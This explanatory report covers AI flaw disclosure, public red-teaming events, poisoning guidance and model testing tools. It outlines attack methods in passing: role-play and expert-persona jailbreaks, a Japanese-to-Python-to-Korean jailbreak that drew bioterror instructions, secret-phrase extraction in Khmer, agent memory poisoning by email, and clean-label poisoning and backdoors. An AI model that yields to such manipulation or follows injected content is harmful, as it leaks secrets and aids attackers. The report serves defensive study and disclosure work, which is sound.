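- Company A has a public bounty that accepts prompt injection.
- Company B has a bounty that requires an NDA.
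- Company C has a security form and a policy that doesn't mention AI.
- Company D gives only an email address.
- Company E has no channel.

**Without routing**, the researcher contacts each company separately, as Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders to do when a flaw affects several AI services. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. At that rate, reporting to five might take half a day.

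The order in which the researcher contacts the companies also matters. If the researcher signs Company B's NDA first, they may no longer be free to tell the others. Company A might fix the flaw in two weeks and want to publish, while Company D hasn't opened the researcher's email and Company E hasn't been told. Publication would then show attackers a method that still works on at least two assistants.

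**With routing**, the researcher answers no, yes and no to the opening questions, selects the five assistants, and explains how to reproduce the attack and how often it works on each. The report goes to the developers and to CERT/CC, which can look for a contact at Company E and try to agree on a publication date with all five developers.

This saves the researcher time and makes it less likely that a company is left out, but it doesn't oblige any company to act. Company C can still decide that prompt injection isn't its problem, and a researcher who wants Company B's reward will probably still have to join its programme and sign the NDA.

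Routing also creates more work for the recipients, since five companies each have to check the same submission. Many people who handle vulnerability reports already say they can't keep up. Security researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI expected a flood of reports that differed only in the wording of a prompt, and suggested using software to group similar ones.

The example also assumes that routing works fully, which it didn't when FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues described it as a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Before the launch, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. Their comments led to improvements such as an "unknown" option, but the paper gives no figures on whether the system saved them time. There don't seem to be any published figures on its use since the launch, and its designers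 have postponed measuring its effect on reporting.

In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called FLARE-AI a first step towards the independent clearinghouse they want. Besides forwarding reports, the clearinghouse would grade each jailbreak on a common scale, set a deadline for fixing it, pay the finder with money from the developers, and publish how long each company took. Grading by an outsider would help because companies currently judge the severity of their own failures. But the plan depends on developers agreeing to take part and pay.

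### Who tells the businesses that use the models

Even if all five companies receive the report, the businesses that use their models may not hear about it. Suppose an insurer has used Company C's model to build an assistant that reads customers' emails. If Company C can fix the flaw completely on its own servers, the insurer is protected without doing anything.

But fixes for prompt injection are usually partial. The insurer might also run its own copy of a model, perhaps after training it further, and a repair on the developer's servers wouldn't reach that copy. The insurer could stop the assistant from emailing new addresses until it had tested a fix, but it has no reason to do so unless someone warns it about the flaw.

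Company C could send the warning itself, because it knows who pays for access to its model. It may not know who has downloaded a free model, or which products contain that model. Longpre and Appel note that companies often build models into their products without telling the public, which makes it hard to list everyone who needs a report. Their proposed centre is meant to reach organisations throughout this supply chain. FLARE-AI doesn't do this yet, and Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through retraining or shared services.

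Other proposals also focus on the companies that make or host models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would first notify the affected developers and governments, so the insurer would presumably have to wait for publication. Transluce's policy covers notifying developers, hosting platforms and the public, but doesn't list businesses that build on a model as a separate group.

Reports can also fail to reach the model's developer, because a researcher who finds a flaw in the insurer's assistant may not know whose model it uses. The Edinburgh study recommends that companies like the insurer either forward such reports to the developer or publicly list the AI services they depend on, with links to those services' disclosure policies. Publishing the list takes almost no effort, but attackers can also use it to learn which model to study.

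CERT/CC comes closest to reaching the businesses that use models. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads its AI response team, expects CERT/CC to issue CVE identifiers and public notes so that companies building on a model, and their users, learn of a flaw. This should work well for flaws in products with version numbers, such as the prompt injection in GitLab, but it will work less well for a hosted model that changes without notice, because the insurer's scanner has no version to check. Someone at the insurer would have to read the note, know which of its applications use that model, and work out what to change.

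A flaw shared by several companies' in-house models is even harder to report. FLARE-AI, CERT/CC and MITRE take reports about any system, but none of them is likely to have a list of, for example, the banks whose fraud detectors share a weakness.

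## Workshops, competitions and public testing events

Staff at banks whose fraud detectors share a weakness might at least meet at a conference. Several regular events cover the security of machine learning or the handling of vulnerabilities:

- AISec is a one-day research workshop that takes place beside ACM CCS, a large academic security conference.
- SaTML, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, is a three-day research conference that also hosts competitions.
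- CAMLIS, the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security, is for applied work, such as detectors that a security team could use.
- The AI Village is a group of hackers and data scientists who run talks, contests and demonstrations at DEF CON in Las Vegas.
- VulnCon is for people who handle vulnerabilities, including those who assign identifiers and coordinate reports.

### Who takes part

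AISec's *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025) lists 24 accepted papers with their authors' employers. Only three had an author from a company: one from Anthropic and Google, one from IBM Research and one from the Italian company Spritzmatter. All three keynote speakers, however, worked for companies (Palo Alto Networks, Google and OpenAI). These figures may overstate the presence of practitioners, since companies like Google and IBM employ many full-time researchers.

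The next edition is due in The Hague on 15 November. According to AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026), it will present 39 papers, 24 about the security of AI and 15 about using AI for security. Roughly a fifth of the programme committee's 140 or so members work for companies, eight of them for Microsoft. Most of the other companies are technology or security firms, and none is a bank or a hospital. Three of the four papers that won or nearly won an award have a company author. Industry may therefore contribute more than the 2025 list suggests, but four papers are too few to show a trend.

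These lists cover authors, speakers and reviewers but not the audience, which could include many more practitioners. But the format suits researchers. Authors can submit original research, position papers, systematic reviews or benchmarks of up to ten dense pages. An engineer who wants to describe an attack on their company's model would have to write it up as one of these. AISec does publish work relevant to practitioners' problems. In 2025, for example, it published Maugeri's count of AI-related CVE records.

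SaTML aims for a wider audience. IEEE's call for papers addresses both researchers and practitioners, and its topics include forensic analysis and machine-learning security in practice. Both programme chairs of the 2026 conference in Munich were academics, according to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026), but that is little evidence of who attended.

Some events mix researchers and practitioners more evenly. Stanford Security Lab's (2026) programme for two days in June put a Palo Alto Networks talk on prompt injections found on real websites next to one from Perplexity AI and Purdue University on protecting browser agents. It also links to videos and papers, so people who couldn't attend can follow the talks. A count of speakers and attendees would be even more useful for CAMLIS and VulnCon, because their subjects are closer to practitioners' daily work.

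### The malware evasion contest

The AI Village began with people who built models to detect malware, intrusions and spam. Its founder, Sven Cattell, wanted more people to learn both machine learning and security. In the AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, he recalls that people there often complained about research papers making unrealistic assumptions about attackers.

In one of the contests announced at the village, contestants had to alter malicious programs so that machine-learning malware detectors would classify them as harmless. The trick that won in 2020 was to hide malware inside another program. A company that runs such a detector can test it against this trick without knowing any of the mathematics.

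Contests like this are good for finding simple attacks that work, but they don't teach newcomers well. Contestants needed to know both machine learning and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). Cattell calls the participation "excellent, but not broad". He considers spam filters and honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers) easier starting points, but workshops on them take a while.

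Cattell found a quicker activity in 2022, when he set up a station at DEF CON where visitors could try to break image generators. For example, if they asked for a picture much larger than the ones the model had trained on, people in it might have eight fingers on a hand. Cattell thought this might make visitors want to learn machine-learning security, though it didn't teach them any. The station led to a much larger event the following year.

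### The 2023 Generative Red Team

The organisers first planned to use image generators, but switched to text because disturbing images affect people more than disturbing text. The companies lost interest after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and people started posting its failures online without warning OpenAI. By the end of January 2023, the organisers had decided to cancel the event. They revived it after they ran a trial with about 30 community college students in March and the White House gave its support.

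Eight developers supplied language models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. To get them to take part, the organisers agreed to hide which model was which and to wait six months before disclosing flaws. Each participant had 50 minutes on one of 156 laptops to attempt as many of 21 challenges as they could, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Judges awarded points for successful attempts.

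The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. The table shows six of the challenges.

| Challenge | What participants had to make the model do | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Reveal a hidden card number | 2,350 |
| Bad math | Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 |
| Network security | Make the participant an administrator of a company's system | 1,378 |
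| Unknown prompt injection | Respond harmfully to a technique not on the handout | 678 |
| Known prompt injection | Respond harmfully to a published technique | 643 |
| Overcorrection | Treat similar questions about two groups differently | 191 |

The credit card, network security and prompt injection challenges were the closest to ordinary security, and together they accounted for 29% of the conversations. Most of the other challenges concerned misinformation, bias or other harmful answers. No challenge involved poisoning or model extraction.

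Participants submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and the organisers accepted 2,702, or 42.3%, although the slides give 45.39%. Neither figure measures how often the models fail in normal use, because participants were trying to make them fail and chose which conversations to submit.

The organisers published their findings in a 2024 transparency report, whose summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The most successful attacks looked much like ordinary use. Participants asked the model to play a role or write a story, or spoke as if they were experts, and the model often agreed with them even when they were wrong. According to the report, innocent users could get false answers the same way. For a company with a customer-service chatbot, filtering out strange-looking prompts therefore won't be enough.

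It is much less clear what the developers learned about their own models. The partner companies received the report before publication, and employees of two of them, Cohere and Google, co-wrote it. But the dataset doesn't label conversations by company. Some companies also supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra protections. A business that uses one of the eight models therefore can't tell whether an attack in the data worked on that model.

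Fortune (2023) reported that fixing the flaws would take time and millions of dollars. There doesn't seem to be a public account of which flaws the developers fixed. The dataset remains as a record, and developers can use it to test newer models.

### The 2024 event and its flaw reports

The second Generative Red Team, in August 2024, was smaller than the first and tested the process for reporting flaws as well as the model. Its rules drew on *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), which defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. AI Village described the process as untested before the event.

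*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public testing event in which 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired with WildGuard, a second model that screens for harmful content. The organisers wrote a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it should perform, and deliberately made its claims too ambitious. Participants produced 200 flaw reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

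Reports went through these steps:

1. The participant sent prompts to the model, mostly through a web page. The software recorded every prompt and answer.
2. The participant wrote a report arguing that the results contradicted the model card.
3. A panel that included OLMo's own safety staff judged whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it violated the model card.
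4. The panel paid for the report, rejected it or sent it back with advice.
5. If the panel accepted a flaw, it could change the model card.

Most participants started with what they knew from ordinary security, where one working exploit proves that a vulnerability exists. One harmful answer from a language model proves much less. According to Colin Shea-Blymyer, a participant who wrote about the event for CSET, the model card claimed that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. If the true rate is exactly 95% and someone asks n such questions, the probability of k failures is

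P(X = k) = C(n, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. With 20 questions, there is a 64% chance of at least one failure, so a single failure is consistent with the model card. The chance of four or more is only 1.6%, so that result would be good evidence against the claim.

This calculation assumes that the questions are a fair sample and that the tester didn't leave out the ones the model refused. The full record of prompts helped the judges check these assumptions. They found that the data behind several reports didn't support the participants' arguments.

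### What overwhelmed the judges

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. The panel had two days to judge 200 reports and, according to CSET (2024), worked nonstop. To save time, the judges did quick checks first and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known type of failure.

The panel paid $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw to keep participants motivated. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks for the smaller prize. At the end of the first day, the panel stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required evidence of a more general failure.

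One security engineer was frustrated by the early rejections and the rule change but kept discussing his reports with the panel. He eventually won two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. His total of $2,350 was nearly a third of the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. That is plausible, but it is only one case, and many other participants may have given up.

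Shea-Blymyer had a similar experience. He first got instructions for a bioterror attack by asking in Japanese, having the model format its answer as a Python program, and then requesting it in Korean. The judges asked for more statistics before they paid him. On the second day, they required reports in English because they had trouble judging other languages. The English requirement was practical for a weekend event, but a company with customers around the world would miss important flaws if it did the same.

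He then asked OLMo to summarise laws that didn't exist, such as Nevada's "AI Sanitation Bill", and it made up their contents. The judges wanted 20 different prompts and he had eight, so he wrote 12 more. His report won the prize for best single submission, and the organisers changed the model card to warn against relying on OLMo for professional advice.

The engineer and Shea-Blymyer both needed several conversations with the judges to learn what a good report looked like. An online programme with thousands of participants couldn't offer that much help. McGregor and colleagues therefore recommend:

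- clearer instructions and examples of accepted reports
- a way for participants to label each answer as harmful or harmless
- a reputation system that filters out people with a history of poor reports
- experts in fields such as law and medicine, or a rule that the model won't handle those subjects
- a public database of accepted flaws

Some of the reported failures came from the way the organisers had connected the two models. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system only asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse. OLMo could ignore that instruction and answer anyway. Participants didn't know about this, and the judges discovered it only while processing reports. An operator who combines purchased models could easily make the same mistake, so documentation should cover the whole system as well as each model.

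McGregor and colleagues seem too optimistic in saying that the new warning about legal advice greatly reduces the chance that responsible users will rely on made-up court cases. The warning helps people who read the model card, but it doesn't change OLMo's answers, and many people who use an application never see the underlying model's card. The jailbreak reports may do more good because the developers planned to use them in the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard.

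Most of this evidence comes from the event's organisers, who are well placed to explain where the process failed and have little reason to invent embarrassing details. Shea-Blymyer's account also supports theirs on the changing rules and the requests for more evidence, though as a prizewinner he isn't a typical participant. But the organisers can't show that their recommendations would work better, because they tried only one process and changed it halfway through.

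### Competitions online

Online competitions are open to people who can't travel and can produce far more attempts than in-person events. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants tried to make AI agents carry out 44 harmful behaviours. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, 62,000 successes and $171,800 in prizes.

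About one attempt in 29 succeeded, and these 62,000 successes are strong evidence that the agents could be manipulated. The success rate doesn't mean that a typical agent resists 97% of attacks, because the total combines different models and behaviours, and a determined attacker can keep trying.

Setting the 44 behaviours in advance probably made the results much easier to judge than the open-ended reports about OLMo. But it also gave participants less reason to look for problems the organisers hadn't thought of, such as OLMo's invented laws. Gray Swan also hid the models' names, so during the contest a company using one of them couldn't have known which results applied to its model.

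Using results from a 2026 challenge in Singapore, the country's media and technology regulator compared attempts to extract a secret phrase from a model in English and in Khmer (IMDA, 2026). The English attempt took just over an hour and 58 techniques. In Khmer, the model revealed the phrase as soon as someone asked whether it knew any special words. IMDA suggests that the model was trained on too little Khmer to recognise that "special words" and "secret phrase" could mean the same thing. One comparison can't show how widespread the problem is, but a company whose chatbot works in several languages could run a similar test in an afternoon.

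The Anti-Backdoor Challenge at SaTML 2026 was a competition in defence rather than attack. According to ACL's *Call for Participation* (2025), contestants had from November to the end of January to develop lightweight ways of removing backdoors from language models without harming their performance on normal tasks. A winning method could help practitioners who retrain other people's models, but only if someone turns it into a usable tool.

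### Who misses out

Travel excludes many people from the other events. AISec requires an author of every accepted paper to attend, and the organisers of its 2025 edition in Taipei warned that some participants would need to apply early for a visa. SeedAI, a non-profit that helped organise the 2023 event at DEF CON in Las Vegas, flew in 220 students from 18 US states who otherwise couldn't have come. Few working engineers have such a sponsor. Many employers never ask their staff to learn about attacks on models, so they are unlikely to pay for staff to travel to these events.

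Practitioners who do attend these events may find little about the models they run. Both Generative Red Team events tested only language models, although the AI Village began with people who built spam and malware detectors. CSET (2024) found that people at DEF CON mostly used "AI red-teaming" to mean testing a language model with prompts. Such prompts can't test a bank's fraud detector, which takes transaction data and returns a score. Research workshops still cover other kinds of model. AISec's 2025 programme, for example, included a research paper on an attack on speech recognition for maritime radio, but many practitioners struggle to use research papers.

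It also seems that no one has published a follow-up on whether attendees of these events changed how they work. The AI Village collected feedback after its 2023 event, including suggestions about managing the queue and offering online demonstrations to people waiting. Organisers could also contact participants six months later and ask whether they had tested a model, started logging its queries or restricted what it could do. Even if few replied, their answers would provide some examples of what people had used and what had stopped them.

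## Guidance documents and testing tools

Guides and testing tools can reach engineers who can't travel to conferences, but in early 2021 neither helped much. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) describes what a Microsoft red team learned from attacking systems that rely on machine learning. Researchers had written more than 2,300 papers in six years, but models got little security attention unless they were part of a security product. Most worried organisations didn't know how to begin, and academic tools often didn't fit what businesses needed. Anderson also found that ordinary measures such as access control and permissions still did the most to protect these systems.

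Anderson's claim that almost 90% of organisations are unprepared seems to come from Microsoft's 2020 interviews, so it isn't separate evidence. His talk is now mainly useful as history. Organisations have since published a lot of guidance for people who don't know where to start, some of it co-written by Anderson.

### Who the documents are for

Vassilev and colleagues wrote the NIST taxonomy for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. They chose its contents through a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. An attack can therefore appear because researchers have studied it a lot, even if criminals rarely use it. Each type has an identifier, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning, and an index links it to the relevant pages. (In June 2025, NIST noted an error on the first page of that index, which it may correct in a future revision,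 according to the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues.)

NIST's taxonomy describes mitigations but has no guidance on which ones an organisation should adopt. It "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should make decisions about AI given the attacks and the limits of the defences. NIST mainly wanted it to provide a common language for later standards and practice guides.

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common flaws in web applications, publishes separate top-ten lists for machine learning, language models and AI agents. Volunteers write the lists for developers and security staff. For the first language-model list, in 2023, they proposed 43 threats and cut these to ten in several rounds of voting. The votes reflect what specialists worry about, which may differ from what attackers do. Each entry includes advice on prevention, usually in general terms.

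The machine-learning list is the least finished. OWASP labelled version 0.3 a draft, and the names of its entries vary between sources. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) calls the first entry "Adversarial Attack", while Astra's *OWASP Machine Learning Top 10* calls it "Input Manipulation Attack". OWASP also runs the AI Exchange, a much longer guide that contributes to its lists and to international standards. The guide groups threats by where the attack happens, so model theft appears three times.

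The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) comes closest to a set of instructions. It has 13 principles and assigns duties to developers, "system operators" who deploy AI, and "data custodians" who control the data. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, although the whole code is voluntary. The code builds on earlier guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Officials also drew on literature reviews and a survey of organisations, and held 12 workshops and a consultation that received 123 responses, according to NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*.

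The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and into a full European standard that December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps most of the UK wording, including a definition of "affected entities" as people who are *not* directly affected by AI, which is presumably a mistake. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw conflicting ones. Compliance is still voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

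### How a bank would use the advice on poisoning

Suppose a bank retrains its fraud detector every month on recent card payments and counts a payment as legitimate if no customer disputes it. Criminals who control some accounts could make hundreds of small payments that resemble a fraud they are planning. Nobody disputes these payments, so the model learns to classify the pattern as legitimate.

Vassilev and colleagues would call this clean-label poisoning, because the attackers choose the training examples but the bank labels them. The attack is also targeted, since it changes the model's answers for only a small group of payments. Availability poisoning is easier to notice because it lowers the model's overall accuracy.

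The taxonomy describes several defences. One early method, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new example before using it. Let A(D) be the accuracy of a model trained on the data D. The developer leaves out an example z if

A(D ∪ {z}) < A(D)

Testing how each example affects accuracy makes sense against attackers who want to ruin a spam filter. It would probably miss the criminals' payments, because one small payment hardly changes the detector's accuracy on ordinary transactions. Testing every example also takes a lot of computation, which later methods reduce.

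Another defence splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote of their predictions. An added example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 50 models vote 40 to 10 that a payment is fraudulent, 14 poisoned examples can't reverse the result, because they can only narrow the vote to 26 to 24. This is a mathematical guarantee, but it doesn't cover hundreds of poisoned payments. Each model also learns from only a fiftieth of the data, which may make it less accurate.

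If the bank discovers the attack later, "poison forensics" can help trace the model's wrong answers back to the malicious training examples. Incident responders need to collect the training data as well as the model for this, so the bank must have kept the data from each month.

OWASP's machine-learning list has separate entries for data poisoning, model poisoning and model skewing. The bank's case fits model skewing best, because the criminals are manipulating the feedback the model learns from. An engineer who read only the data poisoning entry would find useful advice, such as validating the data and limiting who can change it, but might not recognise the attack.

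ETSI requires developers, operators and data custodians to check and clean data, and to repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. That applies to the bank's monthly retraining. But ETSI doesn't name a method or say how many poisoned examples the check should catch.

| What the bank needs to know | Vassilev and colleagues | OWASP, machine-learning list | ETSI |
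|---|---|---|---|
| How to check new payments | Several research methods, with their weaknesses | Verify that feedback is genuine and clean the data | Checks required at each such revision, with no method named |
| How to notice a poisoned model | Accuracy reveals general damage but can miss targeted attacks | Monitor performance and look for anomalies | Log analysis recommended |
| How to recover | Trace the malicious examples | Retrain on accurate data | Ability to restore a known good state recommended |

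The bank would get the most from using these documents together. A manager can use ETSI's requirements to assign the job, and the person assigned can look up possible methods in the NIST taxonomy. ETSI lists NIST's work as a reference, but cites the 2023 edition. None of the documents covers how to spot a payment that is genuine in every respect except its purpose. The bank's own fraud investigators are probably a better source for that.

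### Poisoning in purchased models and public data

Developers of large language models collect training data from so many websites that they can't inspect it all. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and replace their contents. As a basic defence, the dataset's publisher can release a cryptographic hash of each file, so that anyone who downloads the file can check whether it has changed. The hash doesn't help if the attacker altered the file before the publisher computed it.

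ETSI accepts that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document where the data came from. It recommends recording at least the source, such as the web address, and the date of collection. If someone later reports that an attacker took over a website in March, the developer can search for pages collected from it since then.

A company that buys the finished model can't run that search. OWASP's 2025 list for language models advises checking suppliers and tracking where data and models came from, which a buyer can at least ask about. *Development-time threats*, part of OWASP's AI Exchange, recommends protecting training data, source code and configuration against tampering. It also notes that continuous training puts some of the training data in the running system. Tay and Gmail's spam filter were both examples of this.

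OWASP's list for agents also covers "poisoning" of an agent's memory. For example, a malicious email might get an assistant to remember a false bank account number for a supplier. This involves no training, so the operator can fix it by deleting the entry, but only if someone can see what the assistant has stored and where it came from.

ETSI's standard also addresses a gap in how flaws are reported. It requires developers to tell operators about security threats they can't resolve, and operators to tell their users. For example, if an insurer built an email assistant on another company's model, the model's developer would have to tell the insurer about a prompt injection flaw it couldn't fully fix. Developers and operators must also publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. Many AI vendors have no visible reporting channel, so following the standard would be a significant change for them.

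Businesses told the UK government that they needed help putting the code into practice, according to its *AI cyber security* page. Officials responded with an implementation guide, which became ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It works through scenarios, including an organisation that uses a public language model through the provider's API, according to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new Code* (2025). Wiggin, another law firm, says the UK version also suggests what to put in staff training and risk assessments. A small company without a machine-learning specialist should probably start with this guide rather than the standard or the NIST taxonomy.

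### How far the mitigations can be trusted

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the defences they list are weak. Engineers can prove some cryptographic methods secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new attack can show that they don't. One pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and another team got around 13 defences by designing attacks specifically for them.

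Poisoning is no easier to defend against. Researchers have shown that a defender can't tell a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data without assuming something about the attack. Many methods for finding backdoors assume a fixed trigger, such as the same patch in the same corner of each image, but attackers can avoid using one. Another method trains a second model to recognise tampered models, but this requires training thousands of example models first.

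Comparing defences is hard too, because researchers test them under different assumptions and lack reliable shared benchmarks. Many new defences look very strong until someone other than their designers attacks them. Vassilev and colleagues want the people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, which takes time.

There are also theoretical limits. If a language model has any chance of producing a forbidden answer, some prompt will trigger it. The taxonomy still supports testing before release, because testing can make attacks harder than most attackers will bother with. This is sensible, particularly as spammers and phishers seem to prefer cheap methods. ETSI warns operators that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after they apply controls.

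### Four testing tools

IBM started the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library that lets people who work directly with models test them against attacks. Microsoft released Counterfit in 2021 to let security testers run similar attacks from a command line. Two other tools, garak (now an NVIDIA project) and Microsoft's PyRIT, are for testing language models.

| Tool | What it tests | What the user supplies | What it produces |
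|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Evasion, poisoning, model extraction and membership inference | A model or its prediction function, data, and often correct labels | Manipulated inputs or other attack results for the user to measure |
| Counterfit | Mainly evasion, using attacks from ART and other libraries | Sample inputs and a short program that queries the model | A record of attacks that succeeded or failed |
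| garak | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leaks and other failures of language models | Access to a model | Failure rates for each type of test, with the prompts and answers |
| PyRIT | Harmful behaviour that the tester chooses, often over a long conversation | A goal, access to the system and usually a second language model | Stored conversations with scores |

With ART, an engineer usually compares the model's accuracy before and after an attack. For n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, where δᵢ is the change the attack found for each input, the accuracy under attack is

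R = (number of inputs for which f(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ) / n

A model with only 2% accuracy under an attack is clearly weak against that attack. An accuracy of 80% is harder to interpret because a better attack might reduce it to 10%, so the measured figure is only an upper limit on how well the model would do against the best possible attack. A security team also has to ask whether an outsider could make the same changes to the input. An attack that sets exact pixel values may not matter if the system only accepts pictures from its own camera.

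Counterfit requires less knowledge of machine learning, because the tester mainly has to describe how to send an input and read the answer. But someone still has to decide which changes to the input are realistic. For a fraud detector, lowering the payment amount may be realistic, but changing the age of the customer's account isn't.

garak works more like a vulnerability scanner. It sends many prepared prompts to a model and uses programs called detectors to decide whether each answer is a failure. Some detectors only look for phrases that signal a refusal, so a harmless answer without such a phrase can count as a failure. The team should therefore read a sample of the answers before acting on the percentages.

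A test in which every attack fails is also weaker evidence of security than it may seem. If an attack succeeds with probability q on each try, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 5% when q is 3/n. So 100 failed attempts are still consistent with a success rate of almost 3%, and this estimate covers only the prompts tested. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations can miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck would find.

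PyRIT is better for exploring one specific risk, such as a customer-service assistant revealing another customer's order. The tester writes the goal, a second model writes and revises the prompts, and a judge, often another model, scores the answers. This can find attacks that build up over several harmless-looking messages, which a fixed list of prompts would miss. The judge can make mistakes, so it is best to have a person check high scores. The team can then use a confirmed failure to decide what to restrict, for instance by letting the assistant look up only the logged-in customer's orders.

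None of these tools can certify that a purchased model is free of poisoning. ART includes methods for detecting poisoned examples, but they need the training data, which a buyer rarely has. Vassilev and colleagues report that one of these methods, activation clustering, is ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors. PyRIT and garak would find a backdoor only if one of their prompts happened to contain the trigger.

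ART, garak and PyRIT all had new releases in 2025. Counterfit seems to have been dormant for several years, and Microsoft developed PyRIT partly because Counterfit didn't suit generative AI. An unmaintained tool can stop working when the libraries it depends on change, so a team that wants to test a fraud detector is probably better off using ART directly rather than through Counterfit. Release information goes out of date quickly, so it is worth checking each tool's recent releases before choosing one.

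### Evidence of use and effect

Most of the available numbers measure interest. The UK government reports that 80% of respondents to its consultation supported its plan, and 83% to 90% supported each principle. The respondents chose to take part and were judging a proposal none of them had tried. ETSI's publication of the standard shows that standards bodies agreed on the text, but not how many companies follow it.

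Mentions are also weak evidence of use. OWASP's AI Exchange guide has sections on garak and PyRIT and includes tool ratings, which help people find the tools. Download counts would add little, because automated systems often download the same library each time they build a program. AVID's collection of automated test results is better evidence of use because someone ran the tests, but it doesn't show that anyone fixed the model afterwards.

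No published evaluation from 2025 or 2026 seems to show whether organisations became safer by using one of these documents or tools. No usability study seems to have had ordinary engineers try the four tools on their own systems. The closest evidence is the link between knowledge and defences in the 2022 survey, but the survey doesn't show which came first.

A fairly small study could improve on this. Researchers could give half the companies in a group a tool and help using it, then have independent testers attack every company's system a few months later. The testers would need to use attacks that aren't in the tool, because otherwise a company could do well just by blocking the tool's own prompts.
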